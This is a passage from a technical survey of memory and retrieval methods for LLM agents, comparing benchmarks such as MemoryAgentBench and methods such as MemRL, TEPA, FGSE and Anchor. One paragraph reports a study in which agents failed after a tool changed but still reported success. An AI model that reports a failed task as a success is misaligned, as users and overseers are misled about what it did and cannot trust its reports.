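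MemoryAgentBench provides a more independent test. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, feed each system a long text in chunks, with an instruction to memorise each one, and then ask questions. There are 2,071 questions in four groups:

- **Retrieval:** finding the right passage in documents, chats or novels.
- **Learning:** picking up a new skill from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
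- **Long-range understanding:** summarising a novel or solving a detective story.
- **Forgetting:** using the newer of two contradictory facts.

The table shows average scores. The last column, made from LongMemEval, is part of the retrieval group. The memory systems and the keyword search all use GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range | Forgetting | Overall | LongMemEval part |
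|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, latest text that fits | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 | 45.3 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| Zep | 37.5 | 37.5 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 38.3 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, latest text that fits | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 63.3 |

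All three memory products scored lower than keyword search in every group. On the LongMemEval part, Mem0 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini using only its context window, but still lower than keyword search. The histories there run to about 355,000 tokens, and the window holds 128,000. The comparison doesn't include A-MEM.

Part of the gap comes from the setup. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep chunks of 4,096 tokens throughout, while keyword search got chunks of 512 on most of the retrieval tasks and all the forgetting tasks. Their ablation found that smaller chunks usually help retrieval, though it didn't include Mem0 or Zep. Mem0 is also designed to process a pair of chat messages, not several pages of a novel. For these reasons, and because the scores predate the redesign, they are a poor guide to how well Mem0 remembers a user's preferences.

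The forgetting result is harder to excuse, since UPDATE and DELETE exist to handle changed facts. On questions that depended on one changed fact, Mem0 answered 18% correctly, against 45% for GPT-4o-mini reading the text directly. Each fact in this test has a serial number, and the prompt includes the rule that higher numbers are newer. If the extraction step drops the numbers, the model can't later identify the current fact.

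### What Mem0 would keep from the mug run

The learning group is the closest of the four to task experience, and Mem0 did worst there. It scored 32.4% on sorting messages into categories, while keyword search over the raw examples scored 75.4%. A labelled example is useful for its exact wording and label, and rewriting it as a fact about the conversation can lose both.

The failed coffee-machine run has the same problem. Agent programs usually send observations to the model as user messages, and the model's actions are its replies. The 2025 version might extract "Wants a clean mug in coffeemachine 1" and "Mug 1 is on countertop 1". Both are true, but the first is only the goal, and the second is useless in another kitchen. Most of the agent's actions would be lost, because that version extracted facts mainly from the user's messages. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* also reports that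 Mem0's default extractor discards the assistant's messages.

The 2026 version gives the agent's statements equal weight, so it could add "The agent put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1". That may be worse than storing nothing, since it suggests the task was finished. No message contains the useful lesson about washing the mug, and Mem0's extraction step has no instruction to diagnose a failure and no signal that one occurred.

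A-MEM would keep the text of the actions and MemGPT would keep the whole log, so a later agent could at least find the run and work out the mistake. But neither system prompts the model to look for mistakes.

Du's survey calls the two kinds of content semantic memory (general facts, such as a user's preferred date format) and procedural memory (reusable skills and plans). Chhikara and colleagues list procedural reasoning as future work. Zep now sells a separate feature that turns an agent's verified runs into skills. In a November 2026 summary, the Zep team wrote that most agent memory covers facts and past conversations, and that systems that learn procedures have mostly not moved beyond benchmarks.

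Mem0 is still a common baseline for task experience, probably for practical reasons. It installs with one command, needs only two calls (one to add text and one to search), works with many models and has a permissive licence. Readers also recognise the name, and a developer may want to know whether an off-the-shelf memory is good enough. But a new method that stores lessons from failed runs should beat a store of user facts on household tasks, so a win over Mem0 is weak evidence for the new method. ExpRAG is about as easy to build and at least keeps the actions. A paper that uses Mem0 should state the version, whether it ran the package or the paid platform, how many memories it retrieved, and whether it stored the agent's own messages and the outcome of each run.

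## Choosing which memories to show

Mem0's results depend partly on how many memories it retrieves. Every retrieval method has such settings: which texts it compares, how it scores them, how many it shows, when it searches, and whether a program or the agent runs the search. Papers often describe the memory store at length but leave these settings to an appendix.

### Similarity, recency and importance

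Most of the methods so far rank stored items by cosine similarity. If $q$ is the vector of the new task and $m$ the vector of a stored item,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

The designer still has to choose which texts to turn into $q$ and $m$. ReasoningBank compares whole tasks, so it probably won't retrieve the mug lesson for a potato task. Comparing the new task with a description of when each lesson applies might work better, much as Voyager matches plans with descriptions of its functions.

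Embeddings can also miss exact names and numbers, so some systems add keyword matching. *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a stored fact by summing three terms: cosine similarity, the keyword score BM25 and a model's check of relevance. BM25 has no upper limit, while cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so in a plain sum the keyword term can outweigh the others unless the developer rescales it.

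The best-known score with more than one term comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a simulated town whose characters remember what they see and do:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

- Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of in-game hours since the system last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
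- Importance is a model's rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), made when the system stores the memory.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity to the current situation.

The system rescales each term to run from 0 to 1, and all three weights are 1.

This scoring suits characters who should remember yesterday's argument better than last month's breakfast. It suits task experience less well, because a lesson about washing mugs is still useful a week later. Suppose a model wrote "this coffee machine does not accept mugs" after the failed run and rated it 8. Later failures don't lower that rating. Each retrieval also resets the note's recency to its maximum, so showing the false note makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

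### Learning which memories help (MemRL)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, add a term that does respond to failure. Each entry holds a past task, a summary of the run written by a model, and a number $Q$ that estimates how often the entry leads to success. Retrieval has two phases:

1. The system finds the $k_1$ entries whose tasks are most similar to the new one, and ignores any below a similarity threshold $\delta$. If none passes, the model works without memory.
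2. It re-ranks these candidates and shows the model the best $k_2$, using

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}.$$

The hats mean that both terms are z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the candidates' average. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much weight past results get relative to similarity.

When the task ends, the system updates every entry that it showed:

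$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the latest result.

### How a misleading mug run loses its place

Let a success earn 1 and a failure 0, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and one entry shown per task. The agent keeps getting the goal *put a clean mug in coffeemachine*, and the search finds three candidates (all numbers are invented):

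- **A**, a run that put an unwashed mug in the coffee machine: similarity 0.92, $Q = 0.9$, because it has served well on tasks that didn't ask for a clean mug.
- **B**, a run that cleaned a plate and put it in a cabinet: similarity 0.84, $Q = 0.6$.
- **C**, a run that examined a mug under a desk lamp: similarity 0.70, $Q = 0.5$.

Similarity alone picks A every time, and the agent copies it and fails every time.

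| Failures with A | A's value | A's score | B's score | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.24 | −0.09 | A |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.07 | A |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 | A |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.79 | B |

On the fourth task the agent sees the plate run, which includes a trip to the sink. C never comes close.

With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, A would still rank first after three failures. A higher rate demotes bad entries faster but makes every value noisier. Zhang and colleagues show that the variance of $Q$ settles at no more than $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$ times the variance of the reward, provided the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. For an entry that works half the time, $\alpha = 0.2$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 around the true value of 0.5, which is enough to reorder entries that are equally good.

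The example also shows a weakness in the method. A has one value for all tasks, so its three failures on goals that ask for a clean mug also count against it on goals that ask for any mug, even though A was the right example there.

### What MemRL gained

For the cleanest comparison, each method built its memory on training tasks and then used that memory, unchanged, on new tasks. The table shows success rates in percent. MemP is an earlier method that stores procedures written from past runs.

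| Tasks (model) | No memory | Similarity only | Mem0 | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (GPT-4o) | 48.5 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Operating system (GPT-4o-mini) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Databases (GPT-4o-mini) | 84.1 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| ALFWorld (GPT-5-mini) | 83.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| Average | 70.9 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 79.4 |

On average, MemRL scored 8.5 points higher than the agent without memory, and plain similarity retrieval scored 5.6 points higher. The learned value therefore adds about three points here, if MemRL and similarity retrieval differ in nothing else. An ablation on the operating-system tasks changed only $\lambda$, which balances similarity against learned value. Performance levelled off early with similarity alone and was erratic with value alone, and $\lambda = 0.5$ did best.

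Other results in the paper come from running the same tasks ten times, so they combine the effects of retrieval and retrying. On average, MemRL solved 79.8% of tasks at least once, compared with 69.9% for similarity retrieval and 74.3% for ten attempts without memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that have little in common, MemRL reached 60.6%, while a version that used only feedback on the same question reached 61.0%. Choosing among other questions' memories therefore added nothing there.

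The learned values correlate with success. The agent succeeded on 21.5% of tasks where it saw the lowest-valued entries and 88.1% of tasks where it saw the highest-valued ones. This doesn't show that the entries caused the successes, because an entry's value also rises when the agent succeeds on easy tasks, as do Sarukkai and colleagues' scores for stored runs.

### Giving credit to the right memory (ExpHarness and BEAM)

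MemRL gives every entry in the prompt the same reward, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. An irrelevant entry gains value when it happens to appear beside a good one. If an entry starts badly, the system may never show it again and so never correct its low value.

*ExpHarness* deals with part of this. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, run each training task twice, once with the retrieved entries and once without, and compute

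$$r = (s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}) + \eta\, s_{\text{with}},$$

where $s$ is the task score and $\eta$ a weight. An easy task that the agent solves both times contributes nothing through the bracket. The last term still rewards it a little, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and all entries in the prompt still share one reward.

To give neglected entries a chance, the system adds a bonus to each entry's value $u_v$:

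$$b_v = u_v + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{\max(n_v, 1)}}$$

$N$ counts all retrievals so far, and $n_v$ counts the retrievals of this entry. After 100 retrievals, the square root is 2.15 for an entry the system has shown once and 0.43 for one it has shown 25 times. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the square root.

ExpHarness stores skills from successful runs and lessons from failures, and links entries whose texts are similar. A search starts from the entries closest to the task and spreads along the links, so a potato task could start at a potato run and reach the mug lesson one link away. A small model called the copilot reads each task and sets how far the search spreads and how much weight $b_v$ gets relative to similarity. The copilot is trained, but the agent's own model stays frozen.

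The next table gives average scores, in percent, over ALFWorld and AppWorld. S3 is a method that trains a small model to search.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 26.8 | 52.5 |
| MemRL | 30.2 | 44.6 |
| S3 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| ExpHarness | 53.4 | 62.3 |

ExpHarness beats S3 by 9.4 points with one model and 7.0 with the other, and both methods use a trained search. In a competitor's test with Qwen3-32B, MemRL scored 20.2% on ALFWorld's unseen rooms, compared with 35.8% for no memory. Ranking by similarity alone lowered ExpHarness's scores in all five areas tested. However, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations don't isolate the copilot's training or its value updates, so it is unclear how much these two components contribute.

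BEAM goes further on both problems. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single number can't distinguish a memory that worked once in one try from one that worked 97 times in 100. BEAM represents a memory's value as a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all success rates from 0 to 1. If all rates start out equally likely, one success in one try gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With 97 successes in 100 tries, it's Beta(98, 4), with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. To rank memories, the system draws one random number from each distribution (Thompson sampling). The memory with one try would outrank the one with 100 in about 8% of draws, so the system still tries it occasionally.

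BEAM trains a small language model to read the current task together with each memory and predict the two parameters of the distribution, rather than simply counting successes. The mug run could therefore have a high value when the goal is *put a mug in coffeemachine* and a low one when the goal asks for a clean mug. MemRL's single value can't represent this difference.

To assign credit, BEAM reruns the task with one memory removed at a time. Suppose the agent succeeds with three memories in the prompt, fails without the washing lesson, and still succeeds when either of the others is removed. The washing lesson's contribution is then 1, and the others' contributions are 0. BEAM combines each memory's contribution with the average outcome of the runs that included it. With equal weights, the washing lesson gets a training target of 1 and the other two get 0.625 each.

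This takes $K$ extra runs per task for $K$ memories, and it needs a reliable success signal. One run per condition is also noisy. If an agent solves a task half the time whatever it reads, a useless memory will seem to help in a quarter of comparisons and to hurt in another quarter. These errors average out only if the memory comes up in many tasks. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains on reasoning and coding benchmarks, where their agent doesn't act in an environment. Rerunning a long web task several times would take much more compute.

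### How many to show

On the computer-science questions of Humanity's Last Exam, MemRL did best when it retrieved five candidate memories and showed the model three. Showing one gave too little guidance, and showing five lowered the score. ReasoningBank did best with memories from a single past task, which could include up to three lessons. Each finding is specific to a benchmark and a model, so anyone running a baseline should tune the number of memories on tasks separate from the test set instead of copying these values.

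A retrieval method should be able to show the agent no memories, as MemRL's threshold allows. Removing the threshold and the z-scores together raised the share of the agent's failures that were on tasks it had once solved from 4.1% to 7.3%.

### Searching once or at every step

ExpRAG, ReasoningBank and MemRL search once, when the task arrives, with the goal as the query.

FluxMem (Fang et al.) searches its memory at each step, using the latest observation as the query. It fetches facts and similar past runs, along with any skills linked to those runs. If the step goes badly, a model decides whether the prompt lacked something or contained a distraction. FluxMem then adds entries, drops them, rewrites them at a different level of detail, or bypasses memory, and tries again up to a fixed number of rounds.

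On Mind2Web's new tasks for familiar sites, GPT-4.1 mini completed 8.1% of tasks with FluxMem, 3.6% with AWM and 2.8% without memory. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, FluxMem raised Kimi K2's success rate from 52.1% to 64.9%. These gains can't be attributed to timing alone, because FluxMem also changes the store, the score and the number of tries.

ExpeL's ALFWorld ablation is closer to a direct test, and it suggests the opposite. Past runs chosen for their similarity to the agent's latest reasoning step helped less than those chosen for their similarity to the task. Searching at each step makes most sense when it is hard to predict from the goal what will happen along the way.

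### Automatic selection or the agent's own search

In all these designs, a program picks the memories. Many agent frameworks also let the model search its own notes. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) shows how both approaches can fail.

Their benchmark uses ARC puzzles, which require inferring the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees 25 puzzles eight times each, with a new grid each time, for 200 rounds in all. It can request worked demonstrations. Each demonstration or wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget for the round, and an unsolved round counts as using all 16. A control agent plays the same rounds but loses its memory before each one.

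GLM-5.3 Flash played these rounds inside an agent framework called prime-agent. It saved 106 notes, including a rule in words for every puzzle. At the start of each round, prime-agent put at most six notes in the prompt, each cut off after a few lines. But it picked them before the puzzle appeared, so the choice couldn't depend on the puzzle. Puzzles the agent had already saved a note about came back 154 times, and the prompt included a note about the puzzle only 40 of those times.

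| Returning puzzles | Rounds | Solved | Demonstrations bought | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the list | 40 | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| Note saved but not in the list | 114 | 108 | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| Control with no memory | 175 | – | 2.29 | 24.7% |

When the note didn't appear, the agent spent almost as much as if it had no memory. The 40 rounds weren't a random sample, so some of the difference could come from easier puzzles. The agent could also search its notes itself, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 occasions.

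Telling an agent where to look helps a lot. In another experiment, GLM played the rounds and wrote the notes and programs, and then a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to use them on new grids from the same puzzles. The table shows the fraction of the control's spending that Qwen saved, where 0 means it saved nothing and 1 means it spent nothing.

| How GLM's saved work reached Qwen | Share saved |
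|---|---|
| prime-agent's usual six notes | 0.01 |
| The same, with instructions to look in the puzzle's folder | 0.34 |
| The same, with a 1,784-token letter of advice from GLM in the prompt | 0.25 |
| The same, with all 71 saved files in the prompt (about 89,000 tokens) | 0.64 |

Lenton and colleagues traced where the folder route lost value. In the last 50 rounds, Qwen opened the right program 30 times. The program gave the correct grid in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17 rounds without buying a demonstration. Putting everything in the prompt removed the need to search, but cost more than most developers would pay for every request. On puzzles GLM had not seen before, none of the four arrangements saved a measurable amount.

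Two other frameworks, both running GPT-6 Luna, failed in different ways. When asked to save notes, openclaw wrote dozens labeled with puzzle names, but at each effort setting it read one on at most 1 of 131 returns. The other framework, hermes-agent, loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but they contained general advice and made the returns no cheaper. When the instructions specified a file for each puzzle and required the agent to check it first, all three frameworks did so on at least 75% of returns.

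*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends putting a short index in the prompt that points to longer records. It also notes that some older models in Anthropic's memory experiments needed explicit instructions to read their notes. How well an agent searches its own files therefore depends on the model, so a baseline that relies on this may perform poorly with one model and well with another.

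Adding a separate retrieval system to an agent's own notes doesn't always help. *SCLATE* (2026) compared agents' built-in memory with added memory systems across ten models and 346 rounds of tasks. Adding a system lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, eight of them in the Hermes framework, whose built-in notes and skills were already strong.

When tasks have reliable identifiers, a program can skip similarity search. The best memory in Lenton and colleagues' tests with GLM stored one checked program under each puzzle's identifier and ran it when the puzzle returned, before calling the model. This saved 81% of the control's spending, compared with 44% for keeping the demonstrations. A deployed agent rarely gets such an identifier, but a customer number, repository name or website address can serve as a partial one. AWM, for example, keeps a separate set of workflows for each website.

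## Correcting, merging and deleting memories

MemRL stops showing a misleading run after a few failures but keeps it in the store. Other systems overwrite, merge or delete entries in the store, or don't save some of them in the first place. Researchers have put less work into these methods than into storage and search, according to a survey of 435 papers quoted by Bronsdon (2026) in *The State of Agent Memory*.

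### How a wrong lesson reinforces itself

Suppose an LLM judge has wrongly marked the mug run as a success, and the store now holds the lesson "take the object straight to its destination". The next goal is *put a clean cup in coffeemachine*.

1. The search returns the lesson, because the two goals are nearly identical.
2. The agent follows it and puts a dirty cup in the machine.
3. The judge passes this run for the same reason as the first, and the model writes a second lesson much like the first.

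The store now holds two lessons that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same mistake. After a few more rounds, a top-k search may return only lessons that come from that mistake.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied how adding and deleting memories affects agents. It found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which is the behavior behind step 2. This copying carries errors into new tasks as readily as good solutions.

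Zhu and colleagues tested the same link by changing the memory. They picked customer-service tasks where the search returned a lesson that human annotators had marked as endorsing an error. When they removed the lesson from the prompt or corrected its false claim, the agent repeated the error less often. Because they selected tasks with a bad lesson, the result doesn't show how often the loop occurs in practice.

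A lesson can also start out right and become wrong. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a friend's payment address, sends money and saves the address. The next time, it skips the lookup and pays a stranger. *Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models after a tool changed without notice. Agents that had used the tool successfully had stopped checking its results, so they failed but reported success. A memory system that relied on the agent's own verdict would store those failures as successes.

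### What each update rule lets through

The rules below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest. The later ones cost more model calls.

| Rule | Example | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Append | ReasoningBank, ExpRAG | Old and new versions sit side by side, and every misdiagnosis stays. |
| Overwrite | Dynamic Cheatsheet | A bad rewrite destroys a good entry, or the evidence for it. |
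| Vote | ExpeL | A wrong rule survives if the model keeps agreeing with it. |
| Merge | ACE's removal of near-duplicates | The condition that made a lesson safe disappears. |
| Test before storing | GEPA | A lesson passes, then the world changes. |
| Review offline | Anthropic's dreaming | Errors do harm until the next review, and some leave no trace in the records. |

**Append.** An outdated entry does more harm than an irrelevant one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 the current fact and some unrelated memories, and the model answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated memories, it answered only 33 (44.6%) correctly, even though the prompt explained which version was newer. Qwen3's accuracy fell only to 87.8%, so newer models may cope better.

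**Overwrite.** For facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends a memory that overwrites the old value. *AMBER* (2026) found that rewriting can lose useful information in web agents that carry notes from step to step within a task. When the model rewrote its notes at each step, only 25.6% of runs still had the website's error message after two steps, and 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only appended to their notes. The two findings are compatible because an address has one current value, while an agent may need an error message again.

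Overwriting a fact also leaves in place the conclusions the model drew from it. If the store changes a user's city from New York to San Francisco but keeps "needs a dentist in Manhattan", the assistant may still look for a dentist in the wrong city. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this effect on 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the system corrected the fact but kept the old conclusion, and 99.6% when it removed the conclusion too. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the errors came from what the conclusion said rather than from the extra text.

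Counting votes, as ExpeL does, works best when the votes are independent. In the cup example they aren't, because the agent acted on the lesson itself. Counting that run in the lesson's favour therefore counts the same mistake twice.

**Merge.** *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows some ALFWorld memories through repeated merging. A note about using a desk lamp became a general rule as it gained support from tasks with different objects, while the details of a task with a remote control dropped out. Merging also corrected a misreading of early failures, in which the agent had run out of actions while looking for an apple and a potato. After the agent found such objects in later attempts, the memory attributed those failures to the number of actions searching takes. These examples come from a single run. Merging can also drop something useful, as when the invented ExpeL list lost its mention of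 the sink.

### When the facts reverse (TEPA)

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stored facts become false. In each simulated run, the program had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks. A memory entry paired a key (the task type, domain and input type) with the tool that had worked. In one phase, the correct tool changed without notice. They ran the simulation with 50 random seeds, then repeated the test with real data files and tool libraries. A third test used a stream of changing user preferences.

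The table shows success rates during the full reversal.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | – |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 | – |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept pointing to the old tool. Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for this. If the search shows the outdated value with probability $\xi$, and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, the outdated entry costs at least $\xi\eta$ in success rate. Memory is worse than nothing when

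$$\xi\eta > b,$$

where $b$ is the benefit from entries that are still correct. An outdated entry that appears on half the tasks, and that the agent follows 80% of the time, costs 40 points.

Last-write-wins did no better, which is more surprising because it is designed to replace old values. In this test it saved only successes. After the reversal, the old entry led to failures, so there was rarely a new success to replace it. A system that learns only from successes can keep outdated entries for the same reason.

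TEPA counts the evidence for and against each entry. With $s$ supporting and $f$ conflicting observations, it estimates the entry's validity as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA revokes an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The search ignores revoked entries, but an archive keeps them in case the old value becomes right again. An entry with ten supporting observations would need 25 conflicts before $q$ fell below 0.3, so after a sudden change, revocation depends mostly on the recent success rate. Without revocation, TEPA scored 0.211, the same as append-only memory.

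Bronsdon's newsletter describes the 0.21 and 0.31 as agents' scores, but fixed programs, not language models, made the choices in these three tests. This removes random variation but doesn't show how often a real model would follow an outdated entry. The preference test is also weak evidence for having a memory at all, because TEPA's score of 0.910 over the whole stream was statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory.

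TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 0.890 on single-fact questions about short texts in MemoryAgentBench's forgetting group, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering, while append-only scored 0.583. These texts state each new fact directly, so replacing the old one is enough. TEPA scored only 0.040 on questions that combine several facts.

TEPA also needs a key that shows when two entries are about the same thing. "Home city" is an obvious key, but a lesson about washing mugs has no obvious key.

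### Trying to break a lesson before storing it

GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it raises the score on test tasks. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, apply this idea to single lessons, in a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). A model writes each lesson with a condition for using it, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check the result. The system then runs three sets of tasks with and without the lesson:

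- **Transfer (8 tasks):** cases where the lesson should help, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet.
- **Falsification (16 tasks):** cases that look similar but might expose an overly broad lesson, such as a goal that asks for any mug, clean or not.
- **Regression (16 tasks):** tasks the agent already solves.

The system saves the lesson if the average gain on the transfer tasks is at least 3 points, at most 5% of the falsification tasks fail, and the average loss on the regression tasks is at most 1 point. If each of the 16 falsification tasks counts once, a single failure (6.25%) blocks the lesson. If a lesson helps but fails only in a recognisable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again.

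In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 passed the transfer test, which checks whether a lesson helps on similar tasks, but failed on the other tasks. Their average falsification failure rate was 22.8%, compared with 1.3% for the saved lessons. A system that used only the transfer test would have saved these 101 lessons too.

The ablations below show success rates in percent with DeepSeek-V3.1. ACE is the online version.

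| Version | WebArena | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8 | 78.8 |
| No regression tasks | 38.2 | 76.9 |
| No falsification tasks | 37.4 | 75.8 |
| No narrowing of conditions | 37.1 | 75.4 |
| No transfer tasks | 36.8 | 74.9 |
| LLM judge in place of the tests | 36.7 | 74.1 |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6 | 72.9 |
| ACE | 26.4 | 68.2 |

Removing the falsification tasks lowered the success rate on WebArena by only 2.4 points, but the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. A benchmark's success rate may therefore fall only slightly even as harmful entries accumulate.

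Even the weakest version beats ACE by 9.2 points on WebArena, so no single part of the gate explains the lead, though differences in set-up might. All but one of the AppWorld scores for GEPA, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE match those in ACE's own paper, so Tang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. When both used GPT-4o, FGSE led the strongest WebArena baseline by only 2.5 points (39.2% against 36.7%).

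The test also takes a lot of compute, since running forty tasks with and without the lesson makes 80 runs, and the system considers up to three lessons per task. Comparisons of FGSE with methods that use less compute should count these runs and the access to automatic checks that they require.

### Replaying one decision (Anchor)

Yin and colleagues' method, Anchor, uses a test that takes much less computation. After a run, a model picks up to five important decisions, writes a lesson for each, and judges whether each decision was good or bad. For each decision, the system then goes back to that point in the record and computes the frozen model's probability of each possible action, with and without the lesson in the prompt. It doesn't carry out any of the actions.

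To pass, a lesson must change the probabilities of the agent's actions by more than a minimum amount and in the right direction. A lesson from a good decision must make the agent more likely to repeat that decision, which must also be its first choice. A lesson from a bad decision must either make the agent less likely to repeat it or change the agent's first choice.

Much of what a reflective agent stores may make little difference, since most of the 2,785 lessons written for ALFWorld barely changed the probabilities. Yin and colleagues built the memory from 200 tasks, then froze it and tested it on other tasks. These are the ALFWorld success rates with Qwen3.5-27B.

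| What the system stored | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2 |
| Every lesson | 73.4 |
| Lessons with a large enough effect | 74.9 |
| Lessons that passed both checks, from bad decisions only | 83.8 |
| Lessons that passed both checks, from good decisions only | 86.8 |
| All lessons that passed both checks | 96.3 |

The size check alone added 1.5 points, and the direction check added another 21.4. Anchor also stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept everything. On WebShop it scored 73.5, against 62.7 for ReasoningBank, and used about a third fewer tokens, including those for building the memory. On ALFWorld the strongest rival, SimpleMem, reached 92.5%, less than four points behind Anchor.

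The check depends on the model's own judgement of which decisions were good. If the model rates putting the dirty mug in the coffee machine as a good decision, the lesson "take the object straight to its destination" passes because it makes that action more likely.

Anchor also needs a list of possible actions and the model's token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. On ALFWorld it compares only the first token of each action. After picking up the mug, the agent should have gone to the sink basin instead of the coffee machine, but both actions start with "go", so a correct lesson about that step would seem to change nothing and Anchor would reject it. The same lesson tested one step later could pass, because "put" and "go" differ.

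### Review by other models (execute-distill-verify)

In Zhu and colleagues' method, execute-distill-verify (EDV), two models each run a task twice, and a third model writes lessons from the four runs. The system keeps a lesson only if both of the first two models approve it. None of the models sees a reference answer, and the system doesn't rerun the task to test a lesson.

In EDV, 5% of lessons endorse an error, compared with 16% in ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's rate falls to 11% with four runs per task, so comparing several runs helps even without outside reviewers.

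Zhu and colleagues also applied different selection rules to the same pool of lessons, about 80% of which were correct. This table shows their rates as counts for 100 lessons.

| Rule | Correct lessons kept (of 80) | Wrong lessons kept (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 80 | 20 |
| Keep 68% at random | 54 | 14 |
| One reviewer approves | 70–72 | 6–8 |
| Both reviewers approve | 66 | 2 |

The second reviewer removes about five more wrong lessons, but also about five correct ones. This is worthwhile if wrong lessons reinforce themselves, but not if the agent has few lessons to begin with.

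On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the average success rate was 86.6% with EDV, 82.3% with ReasoningBank's four-run version and 76.4% without memory. But the memory systems were tested on the same tasks they had built their memories from, so their scores reflect retrying as well as learning. EDV also drew on three models, while the ReasoningBank versions used one to build their memory.

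Review can't catch an error that all the models share. If both reviewers overlook the word "clean", both will vote for the wrong lesson about the mug.

### Offline review: Anthropic's dreaming experiments

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes several experiments with dreaming, the company's scheduled review of past sessions. 机器之心's Chinese summary, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), and a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), give detailed figures.

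Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. It launched dreaming as a research preview in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and taught developers to use it that month in a workshop, *Agents that remember*. The experiments compare Claude models and set-ups with one another, not with rival memory systems.

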